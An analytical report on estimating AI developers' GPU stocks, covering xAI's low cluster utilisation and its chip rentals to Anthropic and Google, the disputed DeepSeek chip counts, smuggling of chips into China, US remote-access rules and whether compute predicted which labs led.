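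As other writers repeated the figure, they began to present it as the share of chips in use. ypyl (2026), in a blog post dated 1 May titled *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%*, already described the cluster as underused. Mujtaba's headline, *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, went further. Taken literally, it would mean that about 490,000 GPUs were idle.

The 11% figure doesn't show this, because it measures achieved speed. It would be the same whether every chip worked at 11% of its rated speed or half were idle and the others worked at 22%. Some of xAI's chips probably were idle at times. The Information explained that training tends to come in bursts, with quieter periods while researchers study results. According to ypyl's summary, some teams reran finished tests to make their usage look better. But the report gives no reason to think that 89% of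 the chips were idle.

It was bad enough as it was. If the figure applied to the whole fleet, xAI was getting as much training done as a company with far fewer chips of the same kind running at 40%:

500,000 × (11 ÷ 40) ≈ 138,000 chips

### Renting to competitors

On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, which it put at more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs. By the time SpaceX published its registration statement two weeks later, the deal had grown to include part of Colossus 2. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while the capacity came online. In a revised filing, SpaceX put the total at about 325,000 GPUs. In *SpaceX*, the newsletter writer robonomics subtracted the 230,000 at Colossus 1 to get about 95,000 at Colossus 2.

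On 5 June, Google agreed to rent about 110,000 more GPUs for $920 million a month, from October 2026 to June 2029. Reflection AI, a smaller AI developer, agreed to pay $150 million a month.

Reports of such deals usually multiply the monthly fee by the number of months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) did this in its headline, but also mentioned that either side could leave with 90 days' notice. The revised filing added that neither side could give notice in the first three months. Anthropic had therefore committed to about six months, or at most $7.5 billion.

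The terms changed again in the autumn. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared what the two companies had filed:

| Customer and date of terms | Monthly fee at full capacity | Earliest date either side can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | $1.25 billion | Early November 2026 |
| Google, June 2026 | $0.92 billion | About the start of April 2027 |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | About $3.1 billion | Early April and late May 2027, under two agreements |

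SpaceX's accounts suggest that most of this rent was not firm. Over their full terms, the first Anthropic deal and the Google deal would bring in about $75 billion. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reported only $14.1 billion in contracted sales from the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter. That is close to the total for six months of full fees from each customer, about $13 billion, so SpaceX had probably left out most of the rent that the customers could still cancel.

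The Anthropic deal kept growing. At the end of September, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed a Reuters report that put the deal's maximum value at $84.5 billion (凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026)). By late October the maximum was $120.5 billion, with all the capacity due in December. On 22 November, Musk said that Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts, according to Seyfferth's *Musk* (2026). At the efficiency of a GB200, that would be about 12 million H100e, ten times what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. However, this is a supplier's account of what its customer wants, not a signed contract.

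Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, warned that either side could end the arrangement before Anthropic's longer-term capacity arrives to replace it.

### Why SpaceX rented out the chips

In its registration statement, SpaceX explained the agreements as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity" while keeping the right to take the capacity back for its own projects. Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Musk said in May the company had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Grok also had fewer users than its biggest competitor, with about 117 million people a month using its features in early 2026, compared with around a billion users for OpenAI.

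Bloomberg gave a less flattering account in June, which Constantin (2026) relayed in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. According to that account, SpaceX had struggled to make Colossus 1 work for Grok. Its engineers ran into delays when they tried to connect it to two other campuses more than ten miles away. The network was ageing, and the cluster mixed several generations of chips.

Mixing chip types slows training, because thousands of chips have to work in step and the fast ones wait for the slow ones. It matters less for inference, since each copy of a model needs relatively few chips and the operator can run each copy on chips of one type. So Colossus 1 could be poorly suited to training Grok and still work very well for serving Claude. Anthropic used it to relieve a shortage of computing capacity, and doubled some of its usage limits on the day of the announcement.

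Bloomberg's account also makes one of SpaceX's claims hard to believe. The company told investors it was the first to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", but in the same document it arrived at a figure of about one gigawatt only by adding Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

Neither explanation accounts for the newer chips, though. SpaceX also agreed to rent out more than 200,000 GPUs that were probably at Colossus 2, where it was training Grok 5, and those chips weren't old or badly mixed.

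The obvious reason is money. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company was about to go public. It signed the Google deal a week before the final prospectus. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, pointed out that Google is a major shareholder in SpaceX and so had an interest in a high valuation. The share offering may well explain the timing of the first deals, but it can't explain why SpaceX more than doubled the size of the Anthropic deal afterwards.

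The shortage of chips can. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported that Anthropic had been struggling to serve developers and had put aggressive caps on their usage. The rents show how much customers were willing to pay:

| | Anthropic, June terms | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per year | $15.0 billion | $11.0 billion |
| GPUs | 325,000 | 110,000 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $5.27 | $11.46 |
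| H100e | 516,000 | 278,000 |
| Price per H100e-hour | $3.32 | $4.53 |

The H100e figures assume that all of Google's chips are at Colossus 2 and that every chip there counts the same as a GB200. Google seems to pay more than twice as much as Anthropic, mostly because of the type of chip. Both prices are well above the roughly $2 that an hour on an H100 cost in 2024.

Some observers overestimated the return on the deal. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* calculated that SpaceX would recover its investment in under a month, using a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt from an earlier draft of the filing. That figure can't include the chips, because a megawatt is enough for about 480 GB200s, which would cost about $12 million even at $25,000 each. SpaceX's total capital spending on AI from 2023 to March 2026 was roughly $27 million per megawatt. At that cost,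 the chips in the June deal, which Robonomics estimates use about 590 megawatts, would take about a year to pay for themselves, which is still a very good return.

The low utilisation figure is another reason for SpaceX to rent out the chips. If Anthropic could run them at 40% of their rated speed and xAI could manage only 11%, they would do more than three times as much work for Anthropic. Anthropic could then afford to pay more in rent than the chips were worth to xAI for Grok.

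### Was it a retreat from the frontier?

Alderson thought the deals looked like "a serious retreat" for Grok. He compared xAI to a REIT (a company that owns and rents out property) with a frontier lab attached. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) reached the milder conclusion that xAI was turning Colossus into a platform for other AI developers instead of reserving it for its own models.

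But the company hadn't given up on Grok. It told investors in May that it was training Grok 5. It also agreed to buy the maker of the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion, partly because it expected the tool's data to improve its models. It kept building towards the 1.44 million GPUs in Morales's headline. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $16.4 billion on equipment and buildings for AI, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). That was more than in all of 2025.

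The expansion is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then SpaceX was building for tenants too. S&P Global (2026) reported in August that management expected cloud services to contribute most to near-term growth, and was aiming for up to 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027. (It considered 15 more realistic.) In the third quarter, one customer paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion, two-thirds of its AI revenue. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Another 100,000 GPUs in Memphis would have been good evidence of Musk's plans for Grok in 2025, but a year later they might just as easily have been for Claude.

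A better test is how much compute SpaceX would keep for itself. Anthropic's monthly fee rose by $1.85 billion between the June and October terms. At Google's price, that pays for about 220,000 more GPUs, and Reflection AI's fee pays for about 18,000. Adding the earlier deals, customers would be renting roughly 440,000 of the 1.21 million GPUs planned for Colossus 2, as well as everything at Colossus 1. That would leave:

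(1,210,000 − 440,000) × 2.53 ≈ 1.9 million H100e

Epoch AI estimated that the company had 0.64 million H100e at the end of 2025. So even after renting out nearly half of its GPUs, SpaceX could have about three times as much compute for Grok as before. This depends on Musk meeting his schedule for December and on a guess about what the newer Anthropic chips cost. But if he comes close, SpaceX will not have retreated, at least in hardware.

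SpaceX had reasons to want the exit clause even if it had no plan to take the chips back. Musk wrote in May that "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." A right to reclaim the chips was valuable because SpaceX could collect rent while deciding what Grok needed. SpaceX also cited the clause when it argued to the US securities regulator that it didn't have to file the contracts themselves, because its business didn't depend on an agreement that either side could end so quickly. It added that it could easily find other customers for the capacity. By October, it had accepted a longer wait before it could give notice, which makes an urgent need for the chips less likely.

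The most plausible account is that Colossus 1 was more useful to Anthropic than to xAI, the shortage made the rent hard to refuse, and the share offering was a reason to sign quickly. SpaceX may not have decided much beyond that. It told investors that the strategy of its AI business was "still developing".

### What a perfect count would have missed

Suppose an observer in early May 2026 knew exactly how many GPUs xAI had, and the total was The Information's figure of 500,000, with 230,000 at Colossus 1 and 270,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2. Together these are equivalent to 959,000 H100s. Assuming 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the observer would calculate that xAI could do a training run of 3.0 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

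Subtracting the chips in the first Anthropic deal leaves 175,000 Blackwells, or 443,000 H100e. At 11% utilisation, they could do only 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so the observer's answer would be eight times too high even with a correct chip count. This is a pessimistic case, since Nicolls was trying to fix the utilisation problem and SpaceX was still adding chips. But most of the error comes from utilisation, which an observer can't infer from a chip count.

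The observer would also have underestimated Anthropic's computing capacity. Within weeks, Anthropic gained about 276,000 H100e from Colossus 1, equal to nearly a quarter of its total capacity at the end of 2025. Nobody had to make or move any GPUs, and SpaceX still owned all the ones Anthropic was using.

The observer would have correctly concluded that xAI built Colossus to compete at the frontier, but should not have assumed that the company would keep using the chips for that purpose. The best clues that it might not were Nicolls's memo about poor training performance and SpaceX's need for revenue before its share offering.

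## When the count is disputed: DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

Outsiders had a fairly good idea of how many chips xAI owned, but the figures circulating for DeepSeek in January 2025 ranged from 2,048 to 50,000. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023, had just released two models, V3 and R1, that competed with the best American ones and seemed to have cost far less. This alarmed investors, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value, according to Fortune (2025).

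People argued about which number was right. But the numbers measured different things, and most of them could be true together.

### Four numbers for one company

DeepSeek itself gave the lowest figure, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. That works out to just under 57 days. DeepSeek multiplied the hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour to get $5.576 million, and warned that this left out earlier research and experiments. Fortune (2025) repeated the warning but attributed the cost to R1, a different model.

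Four months before the V3 report, DeepSeek researchers An, Bi and colleagues (2024) described a cluster of 10,000 A100s built in 2021 in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*. They wrote that AI developers need "at least tens of thousands of GPUs" because researchers often train several models at once. Together, the two papers showed that the 2,048 H800s were not DeepSeek's only chips.

Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data, told CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," as Fortune (2025) reported. He added that DeepSeek couldn't talk about the chips because having them violated US export controls.

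About a week later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, published SemiAnalysis's estimate. They thought DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hoppers, "which is not the same as 50,000 H100". About 10,000 were H100s and 10,000 were H800s. Heise's *DeepSeek* gives the remaining 30,000 as H20s, a much slower chip worth about 0.15 H100e. The whole stock would then be:

10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 × 0.15) = 24,500 H100e

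| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek | The cluster that trained V3 | 2,048 |
| 10,000 A100s | DeepSeek | An older cluster | 3,200 |
| 50,000 H100s | Wang | Everything DeepSeek has | 50,000 |
| 50,000 Hoppers | Patel and colleagues | Chips of several types that DeepSeek can use | 24,500 |

The 2,048 H800s could easily be among the 10,000 in SemiAnalysis's estimate. The A100s belong to an earlier generation, so the estimate of 50,000 Hoppers doesn't include them. DeepSeek's two figures are therefore compatible with SemiAnalysis's estimate. Wang's claim is not, since it implies five times as many H100s and twice the rated compute. Heise suggests that Wang may have confused H100s with Hoppers in general. If so, his 50,000 is a garbled version of SemiAnalysis's 50,000, and neither figure supports the other.

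Even SemiAnalysis's count overstates how many GPUs DeepSeek could use in a training run. Patel and colleagues say that DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading, and that the chips were in more than one location. Some of the H20s may still have been on order.

### Could 2,048 chips have trained V3?

This is possible to check, at least roughly. V3 is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb:

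6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for this stage. Each H800 must therefore have averaged about 343 trillion operations per second. V3's training mixed 8-bit and 16-bit operations, and this average is 17% of the chip's rated 8-bit speed or 35% of its 16-bit speed. Both percentages are within the 15–35% that Denain and Wu assume for training on H800s, so DeepSeek's figure can be explained without assuming hidden chips.

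*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a general formula to reach a similar estimate of about 2.5 million GPU-hours for a model of V3's design.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, or 11 times as many as V3. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, which is also 11 times as many as V3 uses. The two models were trained on similar amounts of data, so their designs account for most of the difference in GPU-hours.

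The weak point in these checks is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek released V3's parameters, so anyone can count them, but outsiders have to rely on the company's own figure for tokens. Training on twice as many would have taken about twice the GPU-hours.

### Why people wanted a particular number

Investors cared about the count of 2,048 GPUs because they were trying to guess how many chips Nvidia would sell. If a small company could match the leaders for $6 million, perhaps the leaders had bought far too many chips. A higher count eased that worry. Patel and colleagues put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the headline figure, and argued that the new models were already increasing demand for H100s.

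But that question depended on whether AI companies would respond to cheaper training by buying fewer chips or by training better models, which DeepSeek's chip count could not settle. Companies kept buying chips, and Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026 was 75% higher than a year earlier, according to Epoch AI.

Officials and their advisers wanted to know whether export controls worked, and either count could be used to argue for or against them. If DeepSeek had 50,000 smuggled H100s, the controls were being evaded, which might be a reason to enforce them better or to abandon them. If it had needed only 2,048 H800s, perhaps chips mattered less than people had thought. But weak controls had also made those H800s available. Allen testified to Congress that Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China for about a year, until October 2023, and that its disclosed sales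 there in that period exceeded $9 billion.

DeepSeek's chief executive had said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were the company's problem and that money never was. Supporters of the controls could quote this as proof that the controls hurt DeepSeek. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip* that Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought revoking the controls would be a "huge victory" for China. Officials needed to know what DeepSeek would have built with more chips, and they could not learn that from any count of the chips it had.

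DeepSeek's results surprised its competitors, and a secret stockpile of GPUs was a less embarrassing explanation than better engineering. Wang's company supplied data to OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Newsio (2025), and Wang described the contest with China as an "AI war". Elon Musk, who owned a much larger cluster than anyone attributed to DeepSeek, replied "Obviously" to a clip of Wang's claim.

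DeepSeek had its own reasons to prefer a low count, since efficiency was good publicity and admitting to having H100s would have been awkward at best. Wang's account would explain DeepSeek's silence about H100s, but a company with none wouldn't talk about them either, so the silence isn't evidence for or against his claim.

These motives are a reason to ask what each person could have known, though they don't show that anyone was wrong. Wang gave no source beyond "my understanding".

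### What has come out since

The 2,048 figure has held up well, and the arithmetic above supports it independently. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (May 2025) repeats the figure, but that paper also comes from DeepSeek, so it isn't independent evidence.

The 10,000 H100s are still an estimate. Saleem reports in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions* that Nvidia called DeepSeek's work "fully" compliant with export rules. But Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, and a chipmaker may not know where its chips end up after a resale.

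Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 159,000 H100e smuggled into China during 2024, with a 90% interval of 64,000 to 419,000. SemiAnalysis's figure of 10,000 H100s would be about 6% of that median. Wang's 50,000 would be nearly a third, which is a lot for one company with around 150 employees. This makes SemiAnalysis's figure easier to believe, although it hardly proves it.

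The smuggling cases Epoch AI lists mostly concern the people and companies accused of moving the chips, and they don't show how many chips reached DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's newer models have complicated the count further. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had announced partnerships with Huawei but had done very little with Huawei's Ascend chips. By October 2026, a SemiAnalysis article on DeepSeek's support for Ascend and its V4.1 Flash model described a "Huawei-DeepSeek symbiosis". Software support shows that a model can run on Huawei's chips, but not which chips trained it. A count of DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs would now leave out some of the hardware its models can use.

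### Counting chips in China

The usual methods of estimating GPU counts work poorly for a company like DeepSeek. High-Flyer paid for it, so there were no outside investors to leak a memo about its power capacity. It mostly runs its own data centres, so there is no large cloud bill to base an estimate on. Z.ai and MiniMax are exceptions among Chinese developers because they published their computing costs.

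Epoch AI therefore mostly counts China as a whole. These are its main categories, through the end of 2025:

| Chips | How Epoch AI treats them | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips sold officially | Counts them under "China" | About 400,000 H100e |
| Chinese-made chips, mainly Huawei's | Counts them under "China" | Up to about 800,000 H100e |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | Counts them separately, as "China (smuggled)" | 660,000 H100e (290,000–1.6 million) |
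| Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Counts them under the cloud company that owns them | Not part of China's total |

(The second estimate is a subtraction. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.2 million H100e of legal imports and domestic chips together.)

Adding the first three rows gives nearly 1.9 million H100e for the whole country, not much more than OpenAI was using by itself.

Epoch AI added a separate estimate of smuggled chips on 30 April 2026, according to its changelog, so older descriptions of its data can mislead. Its methodology still includes the original statement that it did "not explicitly model" smuggled chips. Readers of its chart have to switch the smuggling estimate on, so a figure for "China" may or may not include it.

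Epoch AI estimates smuggling from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it adds up alleged cases, which total about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, though in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million of them reached China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, of which Nvidia could find about 86,000.

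The hard part is guessing how many cases never come to light. Epoch AI's median is that investigators and journalists detect 25%, a figure that it bases partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every alleged chip really reached China, then:

- at a detection rate of 80%, the total would be about 350,000 H100e
- at a detection rate of 10%, it would be 2.8 million

To estimate from the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplies the number of black-market sellers by how many chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, most of whom handle between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is 530,000 H100 equivalents from the export end and 700,000 from the Chinese end.

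The two methods agree fairly well, but they share some cases. The think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk have published similar estimates, but these are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about sellers.

Customs records are a better check because they come from an independent source. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e.

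Smuggled chips shouldn't increase anyone's estimate of the world total, because Nvidia's revenue already includes their original sale. Smuggling only makes it harder to tell who has them now.

Huawei's chips raise different problems. Epoch AI assigns all of them to Chinese customers as a group because it has no evidence of large sales elsewhere, so its estimate doesn't show which companies have them. It also expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mostly because Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Huawei's Ascend chips may also be less useful for research than Nvidia chips with the same H100e rating. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can.

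An official decision can also quickly change how many chips Chinese developers may buy. In January 2026 the United States began to allow case-by-case sales of H200s to China, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit up to a million. That many H200s would provide two and a half times all the Nvidia compute that China had officially bought since 2022. But shipments hadn't started by the end of January.

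### Moonshot and the remote-access rule

Rented chips are the largest gap in a national count, because the user may be in Beijing while the chips are in Malaysia and belong to a company from a third country. Such rentals were generally legal until November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that a US agency was still trying to map them. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had drawn attention to these rentals.

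The agency probably wasn't the only one struggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

Evidence about a single renter tends to be incomplete and disputed. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers in China containing banned chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight GPUs per server, the dispute concerns only 256 chips.

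A US rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using computers in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

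A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months or so to 12 months or longer if it lost its overseas computing entirely.

This is about as direct a link between hardware and near-term plans as outsiders are likely to see. It also contains a rough estimate of Moonshot's dependence on foreign chips. If each new model takes a fixed amount of computing, then:

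time between releases = computing needed ÷ computing available

The interval would double only if the available compute halved. Moonshot's forecast therefore implies that at least half of its compute is overseas, assuming it wouldn't respond by training smaller models.

Moonshot's behaviour fits the forecast. In early November it was looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud companies, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). In the week of the new rule it dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the end-of-October price of $7.72 an hour for a B300, $150 million would rent about 2,200 of them for a year, or around 5,600 H100e, nearly three times the cluster that trained V3.

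Hardware is more informative here than in the case of Meta's 350,000 H100s because Moonshot is short of chips and has few other uses for them. Losing some is likely to delay a model, whereas Meta could have moved the same number from other uses. The forecast also comes from people who know Moonshot's schedule. An outsider who knew exactly how many chips Moonshot had, but not what its next model needed, couldn't have made it.

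It's still a worst-case forecast from unnamed sources. The rule requires licences but doesn't ban all rentals, so Moonshot may keep some of its access.

### Doing more with fewer chips

DeepSeek is the standard counterexample to any close relationship between chips and models. The H800's slower chip-to-chip connections should have been a serious handicap for a model spread over 2,048 chips. DeepSeek's engineers rearranged the work so that the chips exchanged most of their data while computing. A count in H100e would reflect neither the handicap nor the solution, because an H800 counts as exactly one H100e.

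*Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that even the most effective hardware controls can't completely stop models from improving. That seems right, but it is a modest claim. Companies with more chips can use better methods too, and Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately.

Distillation also weakens the link. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents on the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and produced 10,750 examples for training a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

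Some of the computing behind such a model ran on chips OpenAI was using. It would be counted as part of OpenAI's inference, and a count of Alibaba's or the university's chips would miss it.

Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data. AsiaOne notes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does and doesn't remove the need for advanced chips.

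Distillation may be getting harder, too. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. The Business Times reports that the release was delayed partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and that the new chip rule could push it into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

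## Whether the estimates were accurate and predicted which companies led

Outsiders can't check their GPU estimates for DeepSeek or Moonshot against a true count. The large American companies don't publish complete counts either, but they have disclosed a good deal since 2024, so outsiders can compare early estimates with later, better-informed ones. Even someone who had every count right at the end of 2025 could still have picked the wrong leader for 2026.

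### Early estimates against later ones

In late November 2024, a writer on the forum LessWrong estimated how many chips several companies would have at the end of that year, and how many they might add in 2025. The writer worked from Nvidia's revenue, analysts' guesses about its customers, and public statements. Epoch AI now has figures for both dates, all in H100e:

| Company | Estimate for end of 2024 | Epoch AI's later median | Projection for end of 2025 | Epoch AI's later median |
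|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1–1.5 million | 1.36 million | 3–4 million | 4.98 million |
| Meta | 600,000 | 829,000 | 2.1 million | 2.31 million |
| xAI | 100,000 | 203,000 | 540,000–980,000 | 635,000 |

(The projections multiply the Blackwells that the writer expected each company to get by 2.2, the writer's figure for H100e per chip, and add the 2024 total. Google's also includes new TPUs.)

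The 2024 estimate for Google was the most accurate, and the writer also correctly guessed that TPUs provided two-thirds of Google's compute. For 2025, the writer expected Google to add about 750,000 H100e of Nvidia chips, and it seems to have added about 800,000. But the writer expected only 1.5 million H100e of new TPUs, and Google probably got about 2.8 million.

The 600,000 figure for Meta was Meta's own forecast. Epoch AI's median for Meta's Nvidia chips alone is 603,000, and the rest of its total is AMD chips. Elsewhere in the same documentation, Epoch AI puts Meta's total at only "over 700k". The projection for 2025 came close partly by luck, because the overestimate of Meta's Nvidia chips offset the omission of its AMD chips.

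The estimate for xAI was the 100,000 H100s that the company had announced. Epoch AI thinks that about two-thirds of a second batch of 100,000 was also running by the end of December, and that xAI had about 34,000 H100e elsewhere. The two-thirds figure is interpolated between September 2024 and February 2025, so nobody outside xAI knows the actual number. The projection for 2025 includes the right total, but only because two errors offset each other. It was based on 200,000 to 400,000 Blackwells, when the two Colossus sites probably had about 140,000, and it left out half of the Hoppers.

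The writer's range for Microsoft was 750,000 to 900,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's inputs imply that Microsoft bought about 590,000 Hoppers in 2024, and it reportedly bought 150,000 H100s in 2023. The total is about 740,000 before adding older chips or the first Blackwells, so the range was probably right.

The early estimates were within a factor of about two, and often much closer. The estimates of how companies used their chips were less accurate. They relied on reports that OpenAI would spend $7 billion on compute in 2024, including $4 billion on inference. Later reports put the total at $6.8 billion, but inference at only $1.8 billion.

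Epoch AI's figures are also estimates, however, and they rely on much of the same evidence as the LessWrong post. Both start from Nvidia's revenue and use financial analysts' estimates of who its customers are. Josh You, an Epoch AI researcher, also commented on a draft of the post. If the analysts overestimated Google's share of Nvidia's sales, both estimates for Google would be too high but would still agree.

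### xAI's clusters in the SpaceX prospectus

A company's own list of its chips is a better check. SpaceX disclosed the clusters at Colossus when it prepared to sell shares, and these were running by the end of 2025:

| Cluster | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 200,000 H100s and H200s | 1 | 200,000 |
| Colossus 1 | 30,000 GB200s | 2.53 | 75,900 |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 110,000 GB200s | 2.53 | 278,300 |
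| **Total** | **340,000** | | **554,200** |

When Epoch AI launched its table of chip users in September 2026, it gave SpaceXAI a median estimate of 615,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 551,000 to 700,000. The total from the prospectus falls near the bottom of that interval, which makes sense because Epoch AI also allowed for chips at other sites and in the cloud.

This is less impressive than it sounds. Epoch AI used the prospectus to make its estimate, so the match mostly confirms its arithmetic.

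The prospectus also does not settle the main uncertainty, which is when the second cluster at Colossus 2, with another 110,000 Blackwells, started running. If all of them had been running by 31 December, the total would have been about 832,000 H100e, well above the interval. Epoch AI thinks, based on satellite images, that the site still had only its first cluster in January, and it gives a one-in-three chance that any of the second was running at the end of the year. Its current model's estimate for SpaceXAI is 635,000 H100e, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000.

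Outsiders also have to count GPUs at the right sites. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, defines Colossus 2 as data centres in both Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi.

Anthropic provided a somewhat more independent check in April 2026, when it said it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's median estimates of Anthropic's total power and Trainium2's share of it imply about 820,000 chips at the end of 2025. Amazon was still adding capacity, so the two figures are consistent. Even if Anthropic already had the full million in December, its total compute at the same power would be 1.15 million H100e instead of 1.19 million. But the disclosure doesn't test the estimate of total power, which came from OpenAI's memo.

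### Did the labs with the most compute have the best models?

Suppose that Epoch AI's estimates are right. Someone who had them at the end of 2025 could have tried to predict which labs would lead a year later:

| Lab | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Capability score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 174 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | |
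| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 174 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | |

The scores are those Parekh reported in late November for each lab's best public model on Epoch AI's capability index. He compared only OpenAI and Anthropic because he considers the frontier "a two-horse race". The labs with the most and third-most compute tied for first.

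A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 if they are the same to −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n labs:

rank correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Assume that Google's best model came third, Meta's fourth and SpaceXAI's fifth. OpenAI and Anthropic share the top two places, so each gets a rank of 1.5. Their ranks for compute and models then differ by 0.5 and 1.5, DeepMind's differ by 1, and the other two labs' match:

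1 − (6 × 3.5) ÷ (5 × 24) ≈ 0.82

The relationship looks strong partly because the assumed order is the most favourable of the six possible ones. If SpaceXAI came third, Meta fourth and Google fifth, the correlation would be only about 0.2.

Five labs is also a very small sample. If compute had nothing to do with model quality, a match of 0.82 or better would still occur by chance one time in 15.

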